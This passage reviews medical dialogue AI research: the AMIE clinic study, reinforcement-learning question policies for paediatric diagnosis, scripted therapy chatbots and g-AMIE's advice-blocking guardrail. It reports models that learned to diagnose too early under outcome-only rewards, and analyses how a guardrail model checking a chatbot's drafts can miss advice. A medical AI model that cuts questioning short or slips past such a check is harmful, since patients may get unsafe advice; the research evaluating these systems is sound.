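Other internists rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans alongside those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners, without knowing whose they were.

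| Quality rated | Result | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinic staff better | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinic staff better | 0.004 |

Finding no significant difference among 98 patients doesn't prove that the two were equally good. The clinic's staff also had several advantages, since they could examine patients, consult their records and read AMIE's transcript. But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis to which the researchers compared AMIE's list. Those diagnoses rested largely on the judgement of clinicians who might have read AMIE's suggestions and been influenced by them. Such influence is unlikely to explain the whole result, because AMIE's accuracy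 remained high in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

Clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. Among the other 44, 75% found it helpful, and 57% thought it might have changed what they did during the visit. One described it as somewhat harmful. Most of these clinicians could therefore use the history without an explanation of how the model chose its questions, which is unsurprising because they could repeat any question themselves.

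### From supervised to unsupervised use

A feasibility study like this can show that patients will complete such conversations, that clinicians find the results useful, and that serious problems are not very common under these conditions. It provides much less evidence about a chatbot that a parent uses alone at night.

The absence of safety stops in 100 conversations does not rule out a substantial risk. By the same calculation as for the clinic's test conversations, the true rate of stops could still be nearly 3%.

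The patients were also unusually low-risk. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those who came about their mental health. No patient needed a referral to emergency care, so the results don't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. Participants needed a computer, which probably favoured younger people. Half of them were under 50, although most of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. The study included no children.

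Patients knew that a supervisor was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. After each conversation, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors, and almost all the patients then saw a clinician. Neither the patients nor their clinicians received AMIE's treatment plans, so the plans were rated for safety but not tested in practice. Without a control group, the study can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care.

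According to Advisory Board (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, thinks people shouldn't rely on chatbots as a substitute for doctors, though chatbots can help patients understand their health conditions.

The next step could be a larger study in which physicians review conversations soon after they end and record which ones they would have stopped. This would test the chatbot without live correction but still allow staff to reach a patient who had received bad advice. This design would be too dangerous for emergencies, where an hour's delay could matter. Trained actors could play those cases instead, as FDA's discussion paper proposes. But AMIE's real patients rated its conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, so tests with actors may overstate how well a chatbot would do with a frightened parent.

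## Policies that learn which question to ask next

A parent using a chatbot alone at night relies on it to ask about their child's breathing, because no doctor will ask later. One proposed remedy for missed questions is a separate dialogue policy that chooses each question from a fixed list, instead of leaving the choice to the model that writes the sentences. The policy learns by trial and error which questions lead to a correct diagnosis.

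### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, applied this method to 710 cases from Muzhi, a Chinese website where parents consult paediatricians. The cases cover bronchitis, upper respiratory infection, infant diarrhoea and dyspepsia (indigestion). For each case, annotators listed the symptoms in the parent's opening message and the further symptoms that came up in the conversation. The learning problem has four parts:

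- The state is mainly a table with one number for each of 67 symptoms. The number is 1 if the symptom is present, −1 if it is absent, −2 if the parent isn't sure and 0 if nobody has mentioned it. The state also includes each side's last action and the turn number.
- An action is one step from a fixed list, such as asking about a symptom or naming a disease.
- The reward is 44 points for a correct diagnosis and −22 for a failed dialogue, with one point deducted for each turn.
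- The turn limit is 22, and a dialogue that reaches it without a correct diagnosis has failed.

For the child with the cough and fever, the policy might first ask about fast breathing, which the parent denies, and then about wheezing, which the parent isn't sure about. The state would change as follows.

| Symptom | Opening message | After turn 1 | After turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
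| Fever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast breathing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wheezing | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Runny nose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward for each possible action. After every step, training moves the estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in state *s* closer to a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the last term is the best estimate among the actions *a*′ available in that state. The factor γ, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. If asking about wheezing often leads to a correct diagnosis, the estimate for that question rises. During training the policy also takes a random action 10% of the time, so it tries questions it would otherwise never ask.

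The rewards determine how thorough the policy becomes. If a diagnosis made now has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is 44*p* − 22(1 − *p*), or 66*p* − 22. Asking one more question, which raises the probability to *p*′, is worth −1 + 0.9(66*p*′ − 22). At *p* = 50%, the question is worthwhile only if it raises the probability to about 54%, and at *p* = 80%, only if it raises it to about 87%. A developer could make the policy more thorough by reducing the penalty for each turn. But these rewards treat all wrong diagnoses alike, so in a version that included pneumonia, missing it would be penalized no more than confusing two mild infections.

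Letting a policy practise on sick children would be unacceptable, so it practises on a patient simulator that answers from stored cases. If the original doctor never asked about a symptom, the record usually doesn't contain it and the simulator answers "not sure". The policy then gets no useful information from asking a sensible question that the doctor left out. The habits of the recorded doctors therefore limit even a policy that learns by trial and error.

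On the 142 test cases, the policy diagnosed 65% correctly and took about five turns. A conventional classifier got 59% right from the opening message alone and 71% with all the recorded symptoms. The policy seems to have closed half of this gap by asking questions, but a later study of the same collection found that it uncovered only 4% of the symptoms missing from the opening message. Its six-point improvement over the classifier that used only the opening message also amounts to just eight or nine children. Handwritten rules reached only 23%, but they were crude and picked one of the remaining symptoms at random when they couldn't identify a disease.

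### IMCS-21

Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on a larger scale with IMCS-21, their collection of 4,116 labelled consultations, also from Muzhi. Its ten paediatric conditions are bronchitis, bronchopneumonia, colds, coughs, fever, upper respiratory infection, diarrhoea, dyspepsia, constipation and jaundice. On average, a consultation has 40 messages, parents mention 1.7 symptoms at the start, and about 6.6 more come up later.

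Two annotators labelled each consultation and a third settled their disagreements. The first four tasks in the table test whether models can reproduce parts of this labelling, and the fifth tests the policy. The F1 score combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of correct items it finds.

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Find the medical terms in the messages | F1 of 91% |
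| Classify the dialogue act of each message | 82% correct |
| List the symptoms that came up in the conversation | Complete list exactly right in about 37% of conversations |
| Write a medical report | Correct disease in 62% of reports |
| Choose questions and make a diagnosis | 55.6% of diagnoses correct |

In the policy task, the system receives the symptoms from the opening message. It may then ask a simulator up to ten questions, each about one of 331 symptoms, before it names a disease. Chen and colleagues trained five existing types of policy on 2,472 consultations and reserved 811 for the final test. For comparison, they gave a classifier every recorded symptom from the start.

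| System | Undisclosed symptoms found | Correct diagnoses | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.7% | 40.8% | 9.75 |
| KR-DQN | 27.9% | 48.5% | 6.75 |
| REFUEL | 26.2% | 50.5% | 5.50 |
| GAMP | 6.7% | 50.0% | 1.78 |
| HRL | 29.5% | 55.6% | 6.99 |
| Classifier with all symptoms | – | 70.6% | – |

The best policy, HRL, divides the diseases into groups. A master policy chooses a group and passes the case to a worker policy that specialises in it. HRL missed about 70% of the undisclosed symptoms. When given all the symptoms, the classifier diagnosed 15 percentage points more cases correctly, or about 120 more children in the test set. The turn limit doesn't fully explain the gap, because HRL usually stopped after about seven turns.

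Much of the accuracy apparently comes from the opening message. GAMP was right half the time after fewer than two turns, and HRL used five more turns to gain less than six points. A system can therefore produce a clear record of its questions even when the answers do little to improve its accuracy.

The diagnoses are also hard to tell apart. A child with a cough and fever could plausibly belong in six of the ten categories. Annotators who inferred the disease from the full conversation matched the recorded diagnosis in 84.7% of cases overall, but in only 65.6% of colds. The accuracy figures treat confusing a cold with an upper respiratory infection, which would hardly matter to the parent, the same as confusing it with bronchopneumonia, which could be dangerous.

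### Misread answers

These policies received symptoms as clean data. In a working chatbot, mistakes in interpreting the parent's sentences would enter the state. If "no, he's breathing normally" were recorded as 1 instead of −1, the policy would continue as if the child were breathing fast.

On IMCS-21, the models were worst at recognising denied symptoms. Even when a model had found the right symptom, its F1 for recognising a denial was at most 54%, compared with about 81% for symptoms the child had. Chen and colleagues suggest that denials require more context, because the doctor often names the symptom in one message and the parent answers in the next.

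Small errors add up over a conversation. If the system interprets each answer correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets seven answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. One false entry often leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so errors in 30% of conversations would not make 30% of diagnoses wrong. Still, 55.6% is probably optimistic for the complete system, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

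A live chatbot that has just asked about fast breathing can interpret a plain "no" more easily than the models in these tests, which had to process 40 messages at once. Current language models should also do better than the 2022 models, but neither advantage helps much if the parent answers a different question from the one the chatbot asked.

### A visible action with an unexplained choice

The main objection to these policies is that reviewers still can't see why the network made each choice. A reviewer can see from the record that wheezing had the highest estimated reward and runny nose was a close second, but not whether the fever, the denial of fast breathing or the turn number put wheezing ahead. Critics make the same complaint about end-to-end chatbots, though here it applies to a much smaller decision.

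The explicit state makes the network easier to investigate. A developer can change fever from 1 to −1 and see whether the policy still asks about wheezing. Making the same change in free text can create odd wording. But nobody can check every case this way, because 67 symptoms with four possible values each allow about 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations.

The fixed list also gives a clinic some control. Without understanding the network, the clinic could block all diagnoses until the table contains an answer about breathing.

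*Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) introduces CASANDE, a system that produces a differential diagnosis at every turn. During training, it receives extra rewards for questions that change the differential early in the conversation or bring it closer to the correct one later, and for ruling out severe diseases. On synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases, CASANDE matched the reference differentials better than four other systems (an F1 of 94%, compared with 84% for the next best) and handled severe diseases best.

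Most of this success came from training on complete differentials. Removing the three extra rewards lowered the F1 by less than one point. One branch of the network produces the displayed differential and another chooses the next question, and they share only an internal encoding of the patient's answers. The system does not calculate either one from the other, although a doctor who reads "pneumonia 40%" and then "Is he breathing fast?" will naturally connect the two.

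### BR-Agent

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"*, made that connection part of the calculation. Their system, BR-Agent, first uses a Bayesian network, a set of probabilities linking diseases to symptoms, to turn the symptom table into a belief state with a probability for each disease. If the leading disease exceeds a threshold, or the turn limit has arrived, the system makes its diagnosis. Otherwise it scores every symptom it could ask about:

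$$P_S = \mu\, P_D M_c + (1-\mu)\, P_D M_m$$

*P_D* is the belief state and *P_S* contains the scores. The matrix *M_c* records how common each symptom is in each disease, so it favours questions that could confirm a suspicion. The matrix *M_m* records how much each symptom reveals about whether the patient has a given disease, so it favours questions that separate similar diseases. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two matrices.

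For the coughing child, the policy might choose between asking about a runny nose, which is common in several of the suspected diseases, and asking about fast breathing, which is rarer but more informative. The numbers below are invented.

| | Runny nose | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Score for confirming (*P_D M_c*) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Score for distinguishing (*P_D M_m*) | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Total with μ = 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.165 |
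| Total with μ = 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.265 |

A reviewer can follow every step of this calculation, but the value of μ remains unexplained. A small neural network sets μ anew at each turn, and in this example μ alone determines which question the parent gets.

The readable design did not reduce accuracy. BR-Agent diagnosed 76% of the Muzhi cases correctly, compared with 73% for the best earlier systems, and found 67% of the symptoms instead of 13%. It also beat the 71% that the 2018 classifier reached with all the symptoms, so that classifier was not a true upper limit. On a new collection of 2,374 hospital records covering 12 diseases, BR-Agent reached 82%, and replacing its Bayesian network with an ordinary neural network reduced this to 65%. These results support Rudin's case for understandable models, at least for tables of symptoms.

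To test the explanations, two clinical experts rated from 1 to 5 whether each question made sense given the system's suspicions, and whether each diagnosis made sense given the symptoms. BR-Agent averaged 4.30 for questions and 4.39 for diagnoses. Neither of the two comparison systems, which the researchers had also designed, scored above 3. These ratings measure the plausibility of the explanations. The formula is better evidence of their faithfulness, because the system chose each question using the same suspicion values that the experts saw.

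A doctor who reads the network's probabilities as medical facts could be misled. Liu, Cheng and colleagues report that many of the probabilities stayed near 0.5, the starting value they had used wherever the data gave no estimate. The others may also drift away from real disease frequencies, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities to earn more reward.

BR-Agent also never processes a sentence. Its designers consider processing sentences relatively simple and suggest that fixed text patterns could handle it, which is hard to reconcile with the IMCS-21 results. In one of their examples, the system asks about lung rales, which a parent at home couldn't report because they are crackling sounds that a doctor hears through a stethoscope.

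### VRBot

VRBot works with real messages. In *Semi-Supervised Variational Reasoning for Medical Dialogue Generation*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained it to write two short texts before each reply. The first summarises the patient's state in up to ten words. The second gives the doctor's action as a category (ask about symptoms, diagnose, prescribe medicine or chat) and up to three keywords. VRBot then generates the reply from both texts and the recent conversation.

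The system needs few or no labelled states and actions. During training, one part infers the states and actions using the doctor's actual reply, while another learns to make similar inferences without it. Only the second part runs when a patient uses the system. This avoids much of the labelling that IMCS-21 required, but the learned states are guesses about what the doctor had in mind.

In one example, a patient with suspected allergic rhinitis asks for further suggestions. VRBot writes the state "allergic rhinitis, stuffy nose, sneezing" and the action "prescribe medicine, Nasonex, Montelukast", then recommends both drugs. A reader can see what the system will do. But the stuffy nose and sneezing came from the doctor's questions, which the patient had answered only vaguely. Unlike a symptom table, a list of keywords cannot record whether the patient confirmed or denied a symptom.

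To assess explainability, the researchers drew 50 conversations at random and compared VRBot's action texts with those of PostKS, a system that selects background knowledge for its replies.

| Measure | VRBot | PostKS |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability precision | 44.22 | 30.19 |
| Explainability recall | 82.61 | 56.48 |
| Preferred in a user study | 44% | 16% |

VRBot clearly did better, though in 40% of the comparisons neither system won. The test does not show that the written action caused the reply. To show that, the researchers would have had to change "prescribe medicine" to "ask about symptoms" and check whether the reply became a question. Versions of VRBot trained without the state or without the action mentioned the right medical terms less often (an F1 of 15.1 without the state and 18.3 without the action, compared with 21.5 for the full system). The written state and action therefore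 help on average, but the generator can still produce any single reply without relying on them, because it also receives the patient's own words as input.

### Training language models to ask

General language models write fluent questions, but *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which instructing them to ask more questions made diagnoses worse. The paper describes systems that instead calculate how much each question should reduce uncertainty. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model produce several alternatives, compares their rewards and makes the better ones more likely.

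The simplest reward depends only on the final decision, but it can teach unsafe behavior. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical model on three artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best sequence of questions. In one case of severe abdominal pain, the best policy collected four findings before choosing emergency treatment, while a model rewarded only for its final decision chose after one. Models trained this way often earned more reward on average but failed in rare dangerous cases. When the researchers added a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty, the diagnostic model did better and its results varied less between training runs. However, the test set for that task contained only two high-risk cases.

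Crediting questions individually has become a common remedy. *Dr. Assistant* (2026) compares the model's reasoning and question at each step with a reference. *ATPO* (2026) describes ProMed, a system that uses game theory to estimate what each question contributed. *PCQC* (2026) also considers questions that the model could have asked but didn't.

Information Gain Fine-Tuning, which Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, rewards a model for uncovering facts in a simulated patient's record. Before weighting facts by clinical importance, the reward for question *a* is:

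$$IG(a) = \sum_{e \in U} \bigl(1 - H(p_e)\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*U* is the set of facts not yet revealed, and *p_e* is the estimated probability that the question will reveal fact *e*. *H* measures uncertainty, which is greatest at *p* = 0.5.

As printed, this formula is flawed because it gives a fact 0.71 points whether the question has a 95% or a 5% chance of revealing it. The outcome is nearly certain in both cases. Asking about the child's favourite toy could therefore score as high as a question that would reveal everything. An open question such as "How has he been since yesterday?" might score very low, because it could reveal several facts but isn't certain to reveal any. Verma and colleagues add a quality score from GPT-4o-mini to the reward, which may rule out irrelevant questions.

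They trained two small models on 350 invented cases and compared the resulting patient histories with the original records, statement by statement.

| Model | F1 on 48 similar cases, before → after | F1 on 50 longer hospital records, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.368 → 0.408 | 0.256 → 0.289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.367 → 0.384 | 0.308 → 0.336 |

The improvements are small but appear in both models and both tests. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, helped score the questions and compared the final histories with the records, so the models may partly have learned what works with GPT-4o-mini. Training also treated each question separately, with no planning ahead.

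The list of facts not yet covered exists only during training. When a real parent uses the model, nobody has a complete record to compare the conversation with, so the model chooses its next question from the conversation alone. The policy is then part of the model, and a reviewer can't inspect it separately.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) does the same on a much larger scale. It trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on complete simulated consultations of up to 60 messages, using 57,000 generated cases. Some of the simulated patients withhold information. One has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill", but names it only if the model asks directly. The name matters because some blood pressure drugs can cause such swelling. The reward covers diagnosis, treatment, screening, communication and documentation, with penalties for safety failures.

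With difficult simulated patients, training raised the share of good diagnoses from 81% to 88% and reduced missed red flags by 31%. In 97 cases compared side by side, clinicians preferred the trained model 87.6% of the time. These results are much stronger than those of the symptom-table policies, and the system handles ordinary language, though real patients may behave differently from simulated ones. A model can therefore learn to ask better questions without a separate symptom table. The experiment compared the trained model with its untrained version and not with a structured policy, so it can't show which design asks better questions.

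### MIND and the return of the explicit state

MIND, a system for psychiatric screening, keeps a written state and still uses a language model to choose the questions. At each turn, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, have it fill in a record with five parts:

- what the patient has reported
- which diagnostic criteria still need checking
- which diagnoses remain possible
- relevant guidance from a bank of earlier consultations
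- how reliable that guidance is

During training, the rewards for good reasoning and for resolving open checks use the same record. If the model repeats a question or makes no progress on the open checks, the system makes it try again and can then substitute a stored question.

The researchers used 1,600 Chinese psychiatric records, reserving 400 for testing, and allowed ten turns to classify each simulated patient as having depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, or another condition. MIND was right in 69.0% of cases, compared with 60.2% for the best competing system. The researchers also trained several versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model to find out how much the record contributed.

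| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 63.4% |
| Conversation plus retrieved guidance | 66.0% |
| The same material under headings in the prompt | 66.7% |
| Explicit record used only for rewards | 66.4% |
| Explicit record used only for choosing actions | 67.2% |
| Explicit record used for both | 68.2% |
| Complete system, with stored questions as a fallback | 69.0% |

In Li, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the largest single gain, 2.6 points, came from adding retrieved guidance. Sharing the record between the policy and the rewards gained 1.5 points over presenting the same material under headings, a difference of six patients out of 400. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that sharing the record was the main source of improvement. The shared record does seem to help, since a second, more difficult simulator produced the same pattern, but it improves accuracy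 only modestly.

How well the record explains the model's questions depends on whether it is correct and whether the model uses it. Two medically trained annotators checked 100 turns and found 77.4% of the entries fully correct and 91.8% at least partly correct. The model also receives the whole conversation, so it can choose a question for a reason that is not in the record. A psychiatrist could use the record to spot a missing question about suicidal thoughts, but not to establish why the model asked about sleep instead.

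Other recent systems divide the work differently. In *DongYuan* (2026), the policy is a small separate model that chooses among standard symptom categories and guides the language model. Its design assumes that a patient's answers have limited influence on what to ask next, which would be a poor assumption if a parent suddenly mentioned that the child would hardly drink. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) instructs a language model to write down, between questions, its support for each of four possible answers. This state is easy to read, but because the model writes it, it needs the same tests as any other reasoning text. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), the model receives the conversation history and a menu of available actions, and chooses among them internally.

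The table compares the main systems by what the component that selects the question receives.

| System | Information used to choose the question | Where the choice happens |
|---|---|---|
| DQN policy of 2018 | Symptom table, last actions and turn number | Separate neural network |
| CASANDE | Table of the patient's details and answers | Separate neural network |
| BR-Agent | Symptom table and disease probabilities | Readable formula with one neural weight |
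| VRBot | State keywords, a medical knowledge graph and the conversation | Neural policy network within the chatbot |
| DongYuan | Standard symptom categories | Separate small model |
| MIND | Five-part record and the conversation | Inside the language model |
| Information Gain Fine-Tuning | Conversation | Inside the language model |
| ResidencyRL | Conversation | Inside the language model |

With BR-Agent, a clinic could enforce its required question about breathing through a simple check of the symptom table. With MIND, it could check the list of open criteria, but this would sometimes fail because the list was wrong. With ResidencyRL, the clinic would first have to build such a record itself.

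## Scripts and fixed stages placed around a language model

A clinic can also get a readable dialogue policy without training one. Experts write the stages of the conversation and the rules for moving between them, and a language model writes the messages. Unlike the original version of Tessa, which relied on stored replies, such a system can respond to whatever a patient writes.

### Requested and enforced stages

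To make its chatbot ask about breathing and drinking before giving advice, the clinic could describe three stages in the model's instructions: collect the symptoms, check for warning signs, then give advice. The model would have to keep track of the stage on its own and might still give advice early.

Alternatively, an ordinary program can store the current stage and send the model only the instructions for that stage. This is a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state only under written rules. The model writes freely within each stage, so it could still include advice in a question about breathing. But it wouldn't yet have instructions to advise, and the log would show which stage was active.

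The program also has to detect when a stage is over. Counting messages is reliable but crude, because the parent may have ignored the question. If the question about breathing is stored text, the program can confirm that it sent the question. But if the parent replies "he was wheezy last night, but he's always like that", the program can't determine whether this counts as an answer. Many current designs leave that judgement to another language model. The rule then guarantees only that the chatbot moves on when the second model reports that the stage is complete.

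### A therapy script in eight sections

In *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents*, Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024) proposed a design of this kind for an "AI Therapist". They argued that a language model alone can't reliably follow an overall therapeutic plan, and that nobody can inspect how it reaches its decisions. Their design uses a plain-language script that a psychotherapist can write without programming. They adapted their test script from a chatbot exercise that psychologists developed for a study during the pandemic.

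| Section | Content | Permitted next section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Greet the patient, ask for a name, answer questions | 2 |
| 2. Engagement | Ask how the patient is, offer to explore the problem or start an exercise | 3 or 4 |
| 3. Exploration | Ask about the problem | 4 |
| 4. Selection | Suggest an exercise and agree on one | 5, 6 or 7 |
| 5. Thought record | Guide the patient through the exercise | 8 |
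| 6. Behavioural activation | Guide the patient through the exercise | 8 |
| 7. Relaxation | Guide the patient through the exercise | 8 |
| 8. Ending | Summarise, answer questions, say goodbye | – |

The model receives a whole section at a time, so it can reorder the tasks, skip any the patient has already dealt with, and respond to a digression before returning to the script.

Each turn has up to three steps. The system assesses whether the current section is complete. If it is, the system chooses the next section. Then it writes a message to the patient. In one version, a single model does all this in one output and hides the first two steps from the patient. In the other, an assessor model and a dispatcher model read the conversation as outside observers, and a third model writes the messages.

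In an example from the single-model version, a simulated patient called Nancy begins in Section 1. The model marks the section incomplete, introduces itself and asks how she is, which is a task from Section 2. Nancy says she feels overwhelmed. The section is still incomplete, so the model asks for her name, and on the next turn it asks whether she has any questions. She has none, and the model marks Section 1 complete and selects Section 2, the only move it is permitted. It then asks how she is doing today, which Nancy already answered in her first message.

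The three-model version follows the same route with Nancy. After the move to Section 2, the dialogue model writes that it is glad she found that helpful, and mentions her breakup and her roommate. In the printed exchange, she has not yet received any help or mentioned a breakup or a roommate. A supervisor who read only the list of completed sections would not see these errors.

### The 100 simulated conversations

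Wasenmüller and colleagues generated 50 conversations with each version, using five simulated patients based on case examples from the American Psychological Association. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, played both the therapist and the patients. The larger GPT-4o judged whether each section was complete when the system moved on, and whether the next message made sense.

| Measure | One model | Three models |
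|---|---|---|
| Next section permitted by the script | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| First message after the move coherent | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Section complete when the system moved on | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Average time per turn | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Each version made about 290 moves, of which nearly 40 were prohibited in the single-model version and about 17 in the three-model version. The program could have blocked all of the prohibited moves by checking each choice against the list of permitted sections, but it left the choice to a language model.

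Blocking the prohibited moves would not always have helped the patient. More than 80% of them went from Section 4 straight to Section 8, almost always because the patient had rejected every exercise or asked to stop. The script permits no move for such a patient, so enforcing it strictly would have meant offering exercises to someone who wanted to leave. It would be better to permit that move. Some of the three-model version's advantage may therefore come from following a badly designed rule, and Wasenmüller and colleagues leave open whether following the script or the patient's wishes leads to better treatment.

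The paper attributes the three-model version's lower coherence to how new instructions arrive. When the dispatcher inserts a new section, the dialogue model turns to that section's tasks and may overlook the patient's last message. One patient asked how she and the chatbot could work together on her loneliness and got no answer.

Taken at face value, the completion scores mean that both versions usually moved on too early. GPT-4o marked the therapist down, for example, for not asking whether the patient had further questions, or for suggesting exercises before the patient confirmed a summary of the problem. The researchers reviewed the disputed cases and found no clear failures, only small departures from the instructions to keep the conversation natural. Either GPT-4o was too strict or the therapist models were too lenient, and deciding which would require independent human ratings. Some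 omissions could matter, because a patient who hasn't confirmed the summary may get an exercise for the wrong problem.

The coherence scores depend on the same judge. The share of permitted moves is stronger evidence, since anyone can check a move against the script. The researchers published their code and all 100 conversations, so others can also examine the disputed cases. The researchers' reading of those cases is not independent, because Wasenmüller co-founded and directs Aury, which develops a mental health chatbot, and both co-authors advise the company.

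### Enforced stages with real users

In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot that was forced to follow fixed stages with one that was only instructed to follow them. They randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to use one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. The first followed a 12-state machine for a self-help therapy, and language models judged when the user had said enough to move on. The second received the same prompts as a single set of instructions, and the third had no therapy material.

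Users rated the chatbot as more natural with the state machine than with the same prompts alone (3.96 against 3.04 out of 5), which suggests that fixed stages need not make a chatbot stiff. Its messages were also shorter with the state machine, averaging 230 characters instead of 409. Ratings of trust, empathy and satisfaction did not differ significantly. The version with the state machine also had a long-term memory and a better way of choosing exercises, so the stages alone may not explain the result. The study did not measure how faithfully either version followed the therapy.

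In *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026), a program controls the eleven stages of a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy. It moves to the next stage when

$$G(S_i, r_t) \ge \tau \quad \text{or} \quad T_t \ge T_{\max}(S_i)$$

Here *G* scores how well the client's latest reply *r*ₜ meets the goal of stage *S*ᵢ, the threshold τ is 0.8, and *T*ₜ counts the turns spent in the stage. Language models measure how similar the reply is to a description of the goal and how likely the reply is to imply the goal, and *G* combines the two measures. The second measure is meant to handle replies such as "I don't know how I feel", which resembles an answer to a question about mood but doesn't give one.

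The turn limits range from 2 to 10 and add up to 67, so a session can't get stuck. But the program moves on at the limit even if the client hasn't done the work of that stage. Zhang and colleagues report that their system balanced completing stages with keeping the session short better than other stage-based systems did. However, all the clients were simulated, and completion was measured with the same score that triggers moves between stages, so an overly generous score would also inflate the results.

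*overit*, a chatbot for people distressed by a breakup, follows the approach of Wasenmüller and colleagues. Its developers tested it in a randomised trial. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) gives two reasons for not putting the whole therapy into one prompt. Models follow instructions less well the more they are given, and a model told both to comfort users and to challenge their beliefs tends only to comfort them. So one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reply using the instructions for the current phase, and another checks the last three exchanges against five milestones.

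The chatbot cannot leave the second phase until the user has expressed a limiting belief, such as "I'll never find love again". This is the only milestone that can delay a phase change. Otherwise the phases mostly follow the number of turns, up to a limit of 18, so a session can end without the chatbot challenging the belief.

Of 254 adults in the trial, 171 completed the questionnaire a week later. Distress had fallen by 9.2 points among those who used the chatbot and by 3.7 points among those who only filled in surveys. After about a month, the gap was smaller (9.8 against 7.3 points). This is evidence that a scripted language model can help real people, at least with a mild problem, but it doesn't show that the script was responsible, because no group talked to the same model without one.

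### How g-AMIE takes a history

Google's g-AMIE uses stages, a second model and a physician to prevent the chatbot from giving medical advice on its own. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines such advice as an individual diagnosis or recommendation, such as a drug, a test or a referral. The chatbot collects the patient's history, and a physician later decides what to tell the patient.

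With the coughing child, the three stages might go as follows.

1. **Intake.** g-AMIE asks about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses, and updates a summary before each message. It moves on when it has enough information for an initial list of diagnoses, or when it reaches a turn limit.
2. **Testing the diagnoses.** It lists a cold, bronchiolitis and pneumonia without showing them to the parent, then asks questions that could distinguish them, such as whether the child is breathing fast. It revises the list at each turn and moves on when it is confident enough or reaches another limit.
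3. **Conclusion.** It summarises what the parent has said, asks for corrections, invites questions, and explains that a physician will read the conversation.

If the parent asks whether it is pneumonia, a helpful model may answer. Vedadi and colleagues did not want to rely on instructions alone to prevent this, so a guardrail model checks every draft before the parent sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, with at most three attempts per turn. In the trial, an actor playing a patient asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, and g-AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

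After the conversation, another component writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. Software forces the note into a fixed structure, so it always has certain headings, such as one for allergies. The text under a heading can still be wrong. The physician reads the note beside the full transcript and can edit the note and the message. The physician then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

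### How reliable the guardrail is

To test the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations. All three agreed on only 80% of them, which shows how vague the line between information and advice can be. Vedadi and colleagues used the ratings of the two students who agreed most often as the standard, and the guardrail matched that standard in 95.96% of turns.

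This figure is probably optimistic because the researchers used the same conversations to refine the guardrail's prompt. It also counts missed advice and false alarms together, so if most turns contain no advice, a guardrail can score well while missing many of the turns that do.

As with misread answers, small errors add up over a conversation. As a made-up example, if the dialogue model drafted advice in 10% of its turns and the guardrail missed 10% of those drafts, with independent errors, at least one piece of advice would reach the patient in about 12% of conversations of 13 turns, the average length in the labelled set. The risk also depends on how similar the two models are. Both models in g-AMIE run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the guardrail may be worst at recognising the kinds of advice that the dialogue model is most likely to write.

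### The 60-scenario trial

In the trial, actors played each of 60 patients three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). The human clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results. An AI model checked whether the leading diagnosis was correct.

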